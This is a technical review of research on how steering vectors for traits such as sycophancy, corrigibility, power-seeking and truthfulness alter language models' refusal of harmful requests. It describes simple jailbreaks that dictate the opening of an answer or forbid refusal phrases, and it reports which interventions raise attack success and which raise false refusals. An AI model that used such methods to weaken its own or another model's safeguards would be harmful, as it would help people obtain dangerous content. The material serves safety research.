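A vector aimed at over-refusal is meant to change refusal, so some damage to correct refusals is unsurprising. Modular alignment also requires that vectors for other traits, such as sycophancy, not affect refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested nine such vectors in six models and found that many changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points.

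### Nine trait vectors in six models

Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built the vectors by contrastive activation addition, using multiple-choice questions about each trait. They ran the model on each question twice, adding the letter of the answer that shows the trait the first time and the letter of the opposite answer the second, and averaged the differences in activation at that letter. The traits included sycophancy, openness, hallucination, survival instinct, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), coordination with other AIs, opposition to LGBTQ rights and self-awareness (here, a model's confidence that it is a capable text model).

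They added each vector with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, where a negative multiplier steers the model away from the trait. At each setting, they gave the model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, both unmodified and with two simple jailbreaks. One jailbreak dictates how the answer must open, and the other forbids typical refusal phrases. A second language model judged which answers were unsafe.

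On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points. With the jailbreaks, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50. Steering toward sycophancy, openness or self-awareness generally made attacks more successful, while steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights or coordination with other AIs made them less successful. Reversing the sign of a vector roughly reversed its effect.

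So a vector's name is a poor guide to its effect on safety, and Li and colleagues conclude that the effect is "not semantic but geometric". However, geometry and meaning are hard to separate here. The refusal direction is the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and a prejudiced answer may share some of what makes a request look harmful. The self-awareness questions contrast confidence in the model's abilities with denial of them, which is close to contrasting "I can" with "I can't". If these guesses are right, the geometry follows from what the answers mean.

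### Overlap predicts the change

To test the geometric account, Li and colleagues summarised each vector's effect as the change in attack success rate (ASR) per unit of multiplier:

slope = [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3

For each model they then fitted a straight line through the nine vectors,

slope = γ₀ + γ₁·cos(v, r) + error

where r is the refusal direction, found by difference in means. A negative γ₁ means that vectors pointing toward refusal make attacks less successful. The table gives γ₁ for the jailbreak that dictates the opening, and R², the share of the variation between vectors that the cosine explains, for all three conditions.

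| Model | γ₁, opening dictated | R², opening dictated | R², plain requests | R², refusal phrases forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | −36.5 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | −82.1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | −125.2 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 14B | −180.7 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 32B | −193.4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

When the jailbreak dictated the opening, the cosine explained 85–91% of the variation in five models and almost none in Qwen 3B. Qwen 3B is probably not a real exception, because steering changed its attack success rate under this jailbreak by only 1.4 points on average, which left little variation to explain. The cosine also predicted its behaviour well in the other two conditions.

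The regression uses only nine vectors. Even if they were independent samples, a correlation of −0.93 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.70 to −0.99, so the cosine might explain only half of the variation. The similar results in other models are reassuring, but they come from the same nine traits.

The coefficient γ₁ also grows with model size, which Li and colleagues interpret as greater sensitivity in larger models. Vector length could produce the same trend, because a vector moves the refusal coordinate by its length times the cosine, and the regression includes only the cosine. Li and Kasneci (2026) later trained corrections in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* and used half the multiplier for Qwen 14B that they used for Qwen 7B, because its activations are larger at the layer they steered. Regressing on the dot product v·r would show how much of the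 trend is due to length.

If trait vectors shift a general refusal coordinate, they should also change how often a model refuses harmless requests. Li and colleagues tested this in the Qwen models using two vectors from opposite ends of the cosine range. As the multiplier rose, the self-awareness vector reduced false refusals, while the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights increased them sharply. The second vector's apparent safety benefit was therefore at least partly over-refusal. These results are consistent with a single refusal coordinate with a threshold, as Goyal and Daumé's results suggested. However, a test of two vectors chosen for their extreme cosines can't establish how closely false refusals follow the cosine in general.

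### Removing the overlap

To test whether the correlation between overlap and damage is causal, Li and colleagues projected the refusal direction out of each vector before adding it. Most of the change in attack success rate from steering remained, so the overlap is not the whole cause. In Qwen 14B, with the opening dictated, the average absolute change over all vectors and multipliers fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Averaged over the three conditions, projection reduced the change by 15–25% in the five larger models and 11% in Qwen 3B.

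The cosine explains nearly 90% of the differences between vectors, yet removing the overlap repairs only about a fifth of the damage. These results could both hold if refusal depends on several directions. Suppose it depends equally on five orthogonal directions, and each trait vector leans equally toward all five. The cosine with the first direction would then predict the total effect perfectly, but removing that direction would eliminate only a fifth of it.

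Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that refusal has more dimensions than the one they removed, as the experiments on refusal cones suggest. The second is that non-linear computations in later layers rebuild the removed component.

A third possibility is that any sufficiently large push disturbs refusal, so part of the change has nothing to do with overlap. The regression would not detect this, because a vector that raised the attack success rate by 20 points at both 1.5 and −1.5 would have a slope of zero. The average absolute change does include such damage, and projecting out r would not remove it.

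### Constrained ablation

If refusal has several dimensions, or if later layers rebuild the missing component, the direction to remove should be chosen by its effect on the model's output. Li and Kasneci's method, constrained ablation, does this. It starts from a steering vector v and a random direction r of length 1, removes the component of v along r, and restores the original length:

ṽ = v − (v·r)r

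v* = ṽ·|v| / |ṽ|

Training then adjusts r while the model's weights stay fixed. It needs a measure of refusal that gradient descent can use, so Li and Kasneci list tokens that are common in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". For two probability distributions p and q over the next token, they compute

D(p, q) = Σ p(s)·log[p(s)/q(s)]

where the sum covers only the refusal tokens s. D is usually positive when q makes refusal less likely than p does, and negative when q makes it more likely. The method has three losses:

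- The safety loss is D(unsteered, corrected) on harmful prompts, over the first four tokens of the unsteered model's answer. It rises if the corrected vector makes refusal less likely.
- The effect loss compares the model steered with v* to the model steered with v on prompts about the trait, over 16 tokens. It uses the full Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same sum taken over every token in the vocabulary, and rises if the correction changes the intended behaviour.
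- The false refusal loss is D(corrected, unsteered) on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The order is reversed, so this loss rises if the corrected vector makes refusal more likely.

The aim is to minimise the safety loss while keeping the effect loss below a small tolerance ε (0.003 or 0.005) and the false refusal loss at or below zero. Li and Kasneci combine the three into one quantity,

L = L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε) + λ₂·L_false

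and alternate two updates. The primal update moves r a small step in the direction that lowers L, then rescales it to length 1. The dual update adjusts the weights:

λ₁ ← max(0, λ₁ + η(L_effect − ε))

λ₂ ← max(0, λ₂ + η·L_false)

where η is a step size. The weight on a constraint grows while the vector violates it and shrinks while the vector satisfies it. An engineer therefore sets tolerances and does not have to guess how to weigh safety against the trait. The procedure may not find the best possible r, because the problem is not convex, but in Qwen 14B the weights settled and the constraints approximately held.

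Li and Kasneci trained a separate r for each vector, using small positive and negative multipliers and 1,844 harmful prompts, some in one of three jailbreak templates. They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on plain harmful requests, the three jailbreaks from training and three automated attacks not used in training. The table gives the average attack success rate at a multiplier of 1.

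| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Constrained ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the ordinary refusal direction again repaired only part of the damage. Constrained ablation repaired nearly all of it in Llama and more than reversed it in the two Qwen models. It also worked against the three new attacks.

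The corrected vectors still changed the traits. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 10 for each trait, and the average shift was 105% of the original vectors' shift in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. On borderline harmless prompts, the false refusal rate was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate.

The corrigibility vector is the most relevant to modular alignment, because safety researchers generally want models to accept correction. In Llama, steering toward corrigibility raised the success rate of plain harmful requests by 16 points at a multiplier of 1 and by 44 points at 1.5. Correcting the vector reduced these increases to 0.3 and 7.1 points. Li and Kasneci report that no corrected setting exceeded the unsteered rate by more than 5 points, but this holds only for averages over the three traits. With the corrected corrigibility vector at 1.5, the success rates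 of two jailbreaks still rose by 11 and 12.5 points in Llama.

In a further test on Qwen 7B, the original sycophancy vector raised the sycophancy score by only 0.05 points out of 10, but it also raised the average attack success rate by 10.6 percentage points.

### Removal or an added push toward refusal

Li and Kasneci conclude that a steering vector's harmful component is separable from the component that changes the trait. The Qwen 7B result does not quite fit this conclusion. Removing a harmful component should return the attack success rate to about 24.5%, but the rate fell to 15.7%.

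Constrained ablation can in fact add components as well as remove them. Take v = (1, 0) and r = (0.6, −0.8). The dot product is 0.6, so removing the component along r gives

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

and restoring the length gives (0.8, 0.6). The original vector had no component along the second axis, and the corrected one has a component of 0.6. If the second axis is refusal, the "ablation" has added a push toward refusal. More generally, a suitable r can turn v into any vector of the same length that lies within 90° of it.

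The runs without constraints suggest that this happens in practice. Li and Kasneci retrained the correction for Llama's corrigibility vector with one or both constraints removed. The table gives changes from the unsteered model, in percentage points except for the trait score.

| Version | Attack success | Corrigibility score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
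| Both constraints | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No false refusal constraint | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No effect constraint | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither constraint | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Deleting the whole vector would give zero in every column. With neither constraint, the model refused far more harmless prompts than it did without steering, so the trained vector must have pushed it toward refusal.

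With both constraints in place, the evidence is mixed. In Qwen 7B, the corrected vectors lowered the success of one automated attack by 19 points at a multiplier of 1 and by 32 points at −1, whereas a simple push toward refusal should make a model safer at a positive multiplier and less safe at a negative one. The training method may explain this. The safety loss averages over both signs, so any effect on the log-probabilities of refusal tokens that is proportional to the multiplier cancels out. Only effects that point the same way at both signs can bring the average below zero. The extra safety in Qwen 7B is therefore not simply a fixed push toward refusal, and removing a harmful component does not explain it either. The corrected vectors might disrupt how the model processes the jailbreak text, but the experiments do not test this.

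Simply removing part of a steering vector can also leave a model safer than it was without steering, if the vector's parts have opposing effects. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) gives a possible example. Steering with a contrastive vector cut a Qwen model's refusal rate from 78% to 36%. When the vector's component along the directions to which the model's output is most sensitive was removed, the rate was 98%, so the rest of the vector must have increased refusal.

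The best evidence for a removable component comes from a direction that was not fitted to the vector it corrected. The directions that Li and Kasneci learned for their three main traits had pairwise cosines of 0.24 to 0.84. They averaged the three directions for Qwen 7B and removed the average from the sycophancy vector, which reduced the increase in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7. The directions were not trained on this vector, so they could not have learned a push to counteract its effect, and the improvement probably reflects a harmful component that the vectors share. However, the test covered only one vector in one model, and more than 40% of the damage remained. Training a correction for the sycophancy vector itself brought attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

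Li and Kasneci also tested whether removing more directions would help, using subspaces of one, two, four and eight dimensions for the power-seeking vector in Qwen 7B. Removing one direction left attack success 6.8 points below the unsteered rate and raised the power-seeking score by 1.11, compared with 1.10 for the original vector. Removing two left attack success 8.7 points below the unsteered rate, but the power-seeking score rose by only 0.49. With four and eight directions removed, attack success was 6.8 and 6.0 points below the unsteered rate, and the score rose by 0.96 and 0.95. They conclude that removing one direction gives the best trade-off.

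This comparison cannot show how many dimensions the harmful part of activation space has. The projection of a fixed vector v onto a subspace is a single vector, so removing the whole subspace from v gives the same result as removing only the direction of that projection. One direction can therefore achieve any result that eight can, and the differences must come from how training searched for a solution. A fair test would need one subspace that corrects many different steering vectors.

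### Random directions

It is still possible that any large push disturbs refusal, whatever its direction. Li and colleagues tried to rule out general damage by testing the steered models' knowledge, and found little change. The test was weak because Gemma 7B scored 22% without steering, which is below chance for four-option questions and left little room for a drop. On a second test, the scores of all four Qwen models were identical to one decimal place under every vector reported, which would be surprising if steering was active. Li and Kasneci found losses of up to 9.5 points in Qwen 14B on the same test.

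*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by adding each of 1,000 random directions to a middle layer while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. The added vectors were half to three quarters as long as an average activation. The models refused every request without steering, but with a random vector added, Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 3.8%. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% to 13% across categories of harm, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by less than 1%.

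A push in any direction can weaken refusal a little. Rescaling may be part of the reason. When a push is at right angles to the activation and three quarters as long, rescaling shrinks the refusal coordinate by a fifth.

The random directions seem to be nearly interchangeable. In Llama, 387 of the 1,000 broke the model's refusal of at least five requests. If every direction were equally harmful, chance alone would produce nearly 500 such directions. Korznikov and colleagues also tested 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, which had the same average effect but varied much more. The most harmful feature broke refusal of 35 requests, and 183 features broke none, compared with about 10 expected by chance if all were equally harmful. The worst features represented harmless concepts, including "brand identity" and "providing a list of options".

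Overlap with the refusal direction does not explain why some features are more harmful than others. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine of 0.027 with it, not much more than the 0.016 typical of random vectors in a space of that size. This result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' regression, which may be because the two experiments used different kinds of vector. Difference-in-means vectors for behavioural traits can overlap substantially with the refusal direction, and that overlap may then account for most of their effect on refusal. When there is almost no overlap, steering can still cause the less predictable damage that Korznikov and colleagues measured.

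Random disturbance is unlikely to explain why some trait vectors strengthen refusal. Korznikov and colleagues could not have observed strengthening, because their unsteered models already refused everything. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tested for it by giving Gemma 2 9B harmless questions. Raising the activity of 250 refusal-related features made the model refuse 14–16% of them, while raising random features by the same amount caused no refusals in 150 trials. A vector that sharply increases false refusals, as the one for opposition to LGBTQ rights did, therefore probably acts on refusal more specifically than a random disturbance would.

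Smaller pushes may also be safer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions had no effect when the push was shorter than the activation. With a longer push, one of the three turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers. Three directions are too few to rule out an effect of a few percent, so the lack of effect from shorter pushes does not contradict the results from Llama and Qwen.

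Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest case in which general disturbance may explain the damage from trait vectors. If a trait vector overlapped with the refusal direction, adding it should make attacks more successful with one sign and less successful with the other. But with Li and Kasneci's original vectors, the success rate of one automated attack rose by 30 points on average at a multiplier of 1.5 and by 24 points at −1.5.

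### Steering for compliance and format

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two steering vectors with the sort of practical purpose developers usually have. The first was meant to make models more compliant with harmless requests. They built it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with one opening that refuses and one that complies. On 400 plain harmful requests, it raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. This shows that harmless training data can produce an unsafe vector, but not that separate traits interfere, because the vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed.

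The second vector, meant to make models answer in JSON, was a cleaner test because it concerned only format. Xiong and colleagues computed it by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on the same prompts with an instruction to use JSON. When steering, they set the activation's coordinate along this direction to its average value under the real instruction. This avoids the overly large changes to the activation that may explain the results with random directions. In Llama 2 7B, steering raised the share of valid JSON answers on a format test from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

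Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens of an answer, where refusals normally begin. An answer that opens with a JSON bracket cannot also open with an apology, so steering toward JSON may weaken refusal simply by changing the first words. If so, an ordinary instruction to use JSON should weaken refusal too. Their main experiments compare the steered model with the unsteered one and do not include this control.

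Even if a format vector weakens refusal by competing with it for the first words of the answer, the damage could be avoidable, since a model can refuse in JSON. Li and Kasneci used constrained ablation to correct another format vector, which shortens answers. In Qwen 7B, the original vector raised the average attack success rate by 8 points. After the correction, the rate was 12.3 points below the unsteered model's, and answers were as short as with the original vector.

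## Truthfulness against refusal

Developers can use several published steering methods to reduce false answers, so any interference between truthfulness and refusal is a practical problem. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of making Llama 3 8B more truthful, and each made it answer harmful requests more often. They attribute this to attention heads involved in both hallucination and refusal. The loss of refusal is large and clear in their data, but the evidence for its cause is much weaker.

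### Three methods that weakened refusal

Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a probe on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. It then picks the heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their outputs toward the true side at every token. TruthX uses an autoencoder, a network that encodes activations and then reconstructs them. One part of the encoding represents truthfulness and another represents meaning, and TruthX edits only the first. Both methods raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA but also raised its attack success rate on AdvBench and StrongReject, two sets of harmful requests.

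When Mahmoud and colleagues applied ITI to Llama 2, the 7B, 13B and 70B models complied with 26%, 9% and 21% of AdvBench requests, and with 14%, 24% and 8% of StrongReject requests. Unsteered rates are not given for comparison, but Llama 2 7B answered almost no plain harmful requests in the experiments described earlier. The damage to refusal did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

Some answers counted as successful attacks give little useful help. One of the printed ITI examples is a campfire guide that tells the reader to watch the fire, and a TruthX answer to a request for malware mostly restates the request as a list of tasks. The attack success rate may therefore exaggerate how much the steered models helped.

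For their third method, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a single hallucination direction. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights W fixed and trains a small addition to them. At rank 1 the addition is the product of two vectors,

W′ = W + b·aᵀ

so for an input x it adds (a·x)b to the output, which always lies along b. They attached this to the matrix that writes an MLP's result into the residual stream and trained it on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. They then steered along the resulting direction with a coefficient α. Positive values push toward hallucination and negative values push toward truthfulness.

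| α | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench attack success | StrongReject attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

### What the threshold implies

Refusal barely changes down to −2 and then falls sharply. The vector has little effect at −2, so the stable refusal there is not evidence that moderate steering is safe. The truthfulness gain at −2 is about 1.2 points, roughly the standard error each score would have even if the test used all 817 TruthfulQA questions. The first clear gain, 5.8 points at −3, comes with a 27-point rise in attack success on AdvBench. No setting in the table noticeably improves truthfulness while leaving refusal intact.

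A single refusal coordinate with a threshold would not explain the sudden collapse if harmful requests were spread along it in a bell curve and each unit of α moved them all by the same distance. Assuming a bell curve, the AdvBench rates give the distance from the average request to the threshold. The average request starts 2.4 standard deviations on the refusing side. The first two units of steering move it by only 0.4 in total, the third by 1.4, the fourth by 1.1 and the fifth by 0.2. The StrongReject rates are similarly uneven. So either the requests are bunched together along the coordinate, which is plausible for AdvBench because many of its requests are near-copies, or the model responds non-linearly to steering.

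A non-linear response would be consistent with general damage from a large push. Two of the printed answers from the steered model open with "I'm't excited" and "I'm'd be happy", which look like a refusal and an acceptance run together, and then continue fluently. The push evidently disturbed the first few tokens, where refusals usually begin. The dose table includes no test of fluency or general knowledge, both of which Goyal and Daumé measured alongside every steering effect. It also includes no random direction of the same length for comparison. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a study of deception steering, shows that such controls are feasible, since it scores coherence at each strength and compares the results with six random directions.

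But general damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. TruthfulQA accuracy kept rising to −5, whereas a model that was breaking down should have started to lose accuracy. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports an example of such a breakdown. Steering Gemma 3 27B to follow a supplied document raised its faithfulness from 76% to 93%, but in a finer test of strengths the effect collapsed at about twice the best coefficient. Korznikov and colleagues found that random pushes produced only 4.6% compliance in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, though the lengths of the pushes may not be comparable. Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector, which has nothing to do with truth, lowered refusal on another set of harmful requests from 85% to 70% in Gemma 7B but only from 25% to 23% in Llama 3 8B.

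The vector may also make the model more willing to answer, whether or not the answer is true. Mahmoud and colleagues define truthfulness as factual accuracy with little "unnecessary suppression of information", which builds some opposition to refusal into the trait. Their example of a truth-seeking answer gives six crime rates in response to a question about race and crime, and the rates look invented because they all end in 44.6 or 44.9. If the unsteered model loses points on TruthfulQA by hedging or declining, a vector for willingness to answer would raise both its score and its attack success rate. Scoring hedges, refusals and false statements separately would test this.

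### Heads that support false answers and refusals

To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what each attention head contributes to false answers. They took questions with one right and one wrong answer, set a head's output to zero, and recorded how far the log-probability of each answer fell:

I_right = log P(right answer) − log P(right answer, head removed)

I_wrong = log P(wrong answer) − log P(wrong answer, head removed)

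The head's contrastive influence is the difference,

C = I_wrong − I_right

A positive C means the head favours the wrong answer. For example, if a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 60% and removing a head lowers it to 50%, C is about 0.4. Mahmoud and colleagues call heads with a positive C "hallucination heads". They found refusal heads the same way, using 157 harmful requests with a refusal as one answer and a harmful reply as the other. Many heads were in both groups, and steering toward truthfulness weakened both.

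The method may have produced part of this overlap. Both tests asked the model to choose between two options by replying A or B, so heads that handle multiple-choice questions could rank high on both. Mahmoud and colleagues also chose the 157 requests because truthfulness steering had made the model answer them. That favours requests whose refusal depends on whatever the steering disrupts.

They then disabled the 20 top heads on both lists and boosted the heads that do not support refusal, and attack success rose sharply. This confirms that the 20 heads matter for refusal, but attack success would have risen even if their role in hallucination were a coincidence. To show shared content, they would need to disable 20 equally strong refusal heads that are not hallucination heads and compare the effect on refusal. They would also need to measure truthfulness after disabling the shared heads,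 because if one signal produces both refusals and false answers, removing it should make the model more truthful as well as less safe. The experiment measured only attack success, and boosting other heads at the same time makes that result harder to interpret.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) shows how much these controls matter for a different pair of traits. It compared the heads most important for sycophancy with those most important for distinguishing true from false statements. In 12 models, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same. Unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic also shared heads four to seven times as often as chance would predict, so some overlap is normal. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy in judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. This shows that heads can rank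 high for two tasks but be needed for only one of them.

Pandey also found shared heads that write along different directions. Agreement with opinions, where no answer is factually right, used many of the same heads as sycophancy about facts. But the direction for opinion agreement was nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. The overlap that Mahmoud and colleagues found may also come from shared heads that write along different directions.

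### Keeping training away from refusal features

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal too. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the cause is the same: training suppresses hallucination heads to improve accuracy and takes refusal down with them. Their remedy starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of attention heads. They identify the features that contribute most to refusals, using about 200 harmful prompts, and those that contribute most to wrong answers, using 500 commonsense questions. They discard features that appear on both lists. The remaining refusal features span a subspace, and the columns of a matrix Q form an orthonormal basis for it. At each training step, they replace the gradient g, which sets the direction in which the weights change, with

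g⊥ = g − QQᵀg

Other researchers used a projection to remove the refusal direction from a steering vector. This method extends that projection to many directions and applies it to training. It assumes that refusal occupies a subspace that training can avoid, which some researchers doubt.

The table shows Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. The average covers seven tests of reasoning and language.

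| Version | Average accuracy | AdvBench attack success | StrongReject attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 0.77% | 0.32% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.7% | 9.23% | 9.90% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 76.4% | 2.88% | 0.96% |
| Refusal features protected | 75.1% | 0.58% | 0.00% |

Mahmoud and colleagues claim that their method is about 19 points more accurate than plain fine-tuning, but this figure rests on an arithmetic error. They report an average of 56.15% for plain fine-tuning, whereas the seven scores in their table average 68.7%, so the gain is about 6.4 points. The revised version of the paper repeats the mistake. The average for SaLoRA, a rival method, is also wrong and should be 54.8% rather than 38.97%, and the average for plain fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 7B should be 70.0% rather than 61.26%.

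LoRA is the fairer comparison because the new method is itself a form of LoRA. Protecting refusal features lowers accuracy by 1.3 points compared with ordinary LoRA, and it reduces AdvBench attack success from 2.88% to 0.58%, or from 15 unsafe answers to 3 out of 520 requests. The new method also had access to 200 harmful prompts that ordinary LoRA did not use.

Two further tests strengthen the evidence that protecting refusal features helps. When Mahmoud and colleagues protected 100 random features per layer instead, attack success on AdvBench was 3.08%, about the same as with no protection, so the choice of features matters. They also added harmful instructions with harmful answers to the training set, in an amount equal to a tenth of the data. Attack success on AdvBench then reached 55% with LoRA and 40% with random features protected, but only 4% with refusal features protected.

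These results don't fit well with the explanation that inspired the method. The method protects only refusal features that are *not* important for hallucination, and that was enough to preserve refusal. So the shared features can't have been essential, unless training happened to leave them unchanged. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B also fit the explanation poorly. LoRA fine-tuning lowered its TruthfulQA score from 47.3% to 43.8% and raised StrongReject attack success from 1.3% to 3.2%, so truthfulness and refusal both got worse. With refusal features protected, TruthfulQA was 49.3% and attack success was 1.6%. The gain in truthfulness is too small to be certain, but nothing here suggests that a model must give up refusal to stay accurate.

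Mahmoud and colleagues did not apply the remedy to ITI, TruthX or the reversed hallucination direction, so they also did not test whether it repairs the original problem.

### Reducing hallucination can also strengthen refusal

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three models on data full of hallucinations appeared to erode refusal substantially. If truthfulness and refusal were opposite ends of one mechanism, this training should have made the models refuse more. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the weights shift less toward that trait. Doing this with a hallucination vector sharply lowered attack success on all three models, at steering strengths that did not reduce capability.

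Most of the improvement in safety came at steering strengths that left hallucination almost unchanged, with trait expression still above 96%. The vector may simply have blocked some damage from fine-tuning that had little to do with hallucination. Refusal also recovered only partly, and on one benchmark the steered Qwen 2.5 14B still complied with about 40% of unsafe requests.

Siu and colleagues found that hallucination vectors can affect traits other than refusal, including political views. One difficulty is that "hallucination" covers several failures, so a vector for one may not represent another.

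### Two kinds of hallucination

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates false answers by how the model reaches them. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" produces an associated hallucination, because it draws on a real association between the two names. A model that has never learned anything about a Brenda Johnston may also name a city as her birthplace, but this is an unassociated hallucination because it draws on no such association.

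They sorted 12,293 answers from Llama 3 8B by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the predicted next token changed. They counted a false answer as an associated hallucination if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. This gave 1,406 associated hallucinations, 7,381 unassociated ones and 3,506 correct answers. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because the measure is continuous and many correct answers must also fall below it.

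At layer 25, activations for unassociated hallucinations formed a cluster, with an average pairwise cosine of about 0.5. Activations for correct answers and associated hallucinations overlapped and were more spread out, with cosines of about 0.2. A probe on the last token distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For associated hallucinations, the AUROC was only 0.69. Even the 0.93 may partly reflect how well known the subject is, since Wikipedia page views alone gave 0.87.

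Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse questions that had produced one kind of hallucination, while still answering questions it had got right. The table gives refusal rates on new questions.

| Trained to refuse | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated hallucinations | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated hallucinations | 23.5% | 33% | not given |

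Training on unassociated hallucinations generalised well to new examples of the same kind. But the resulting model refused associated hallucinations no more often than questions it could answer correctly, so it had learned to recognise missing knowledge rather than falsehood. Training on associated hallucinations hardly generalised.

This matters for Mahmoud and colleagues' direction because they trained it on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. Those errors seem closer to associated hallucinations, for which Cheang and colleagues found no clear separate direction. A rank-1 adapter always yields a direction, so this one may describe a style of answering more than a mechanism of error. The natural remedy for an unassociated hallucination, however, is to say "I don't know", which is itself a refusal. Interference between truthfulness and refusal might therefore change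 sign depending on which errors a developer tries to remove.

### "I don't know" and "I won't"

That depends on whether admissions of ignorance share a direction with safety refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unknowable, and another asks about something real but sensitive. Each has a nearly identical control that the model should answer. Subtracting the controls' activations gives a direction for each type of refusal. In six models, three of which had extra training in both types, the cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79.

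A probe trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above chance. Son and colleagues suggest that earlier layers determine whether the model refuses and later layers determine the grounds. However, they kept only sets in which all six models refused both of the prompts they were meant to refuse. They also measured activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model is about to refuse. The shared component could therefore be little more than the decision to refuse. Less typical refusals may not share it, since the direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of only 0.13 with safety refusal in the eleven-category study.

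A vector that makes a model admit ignorance more often would probably also make it refuse more requests on safety grounds, perhaps including harmless ones, because the two directions have a cosine above 0.7. When Son and colleagues taught safety refusal first and knowledge refusal second, the rate of safety refusals stayed high, but general ability and factual accuracy fell substantially. Teaching knowledge refusal first avoided most of that loss.

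Different directions can turn wrong answers into refusals. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe that separated refusals from wrong answers had a cosine of 0.46 with the difference in means for the same two groups, and only 0.16 with a single sparse autoencoder feature that also controlled refusal. Yet pushing along either the probe's direction or the feature's changed wrong answers into refusals, and the resulting behaviour looked identical. As with the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues traced, a low cosine did not mean separate mechanisms.

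### Directions for honesty and deception

An honesty direction ought to separate what a model represents as true from what it asserts, but many published ones mix the two. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the direction between true and false statements twice, once with Llama 3.1 8B instructed to be honest and once with it instructed to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel in early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and were nearly opposite by the late layers. The same happened when they instructed the model to agree with the user's false belief. For hallucinated answers, the true and false groups were harder to separate and formed curves, so a single direction was not well defined.

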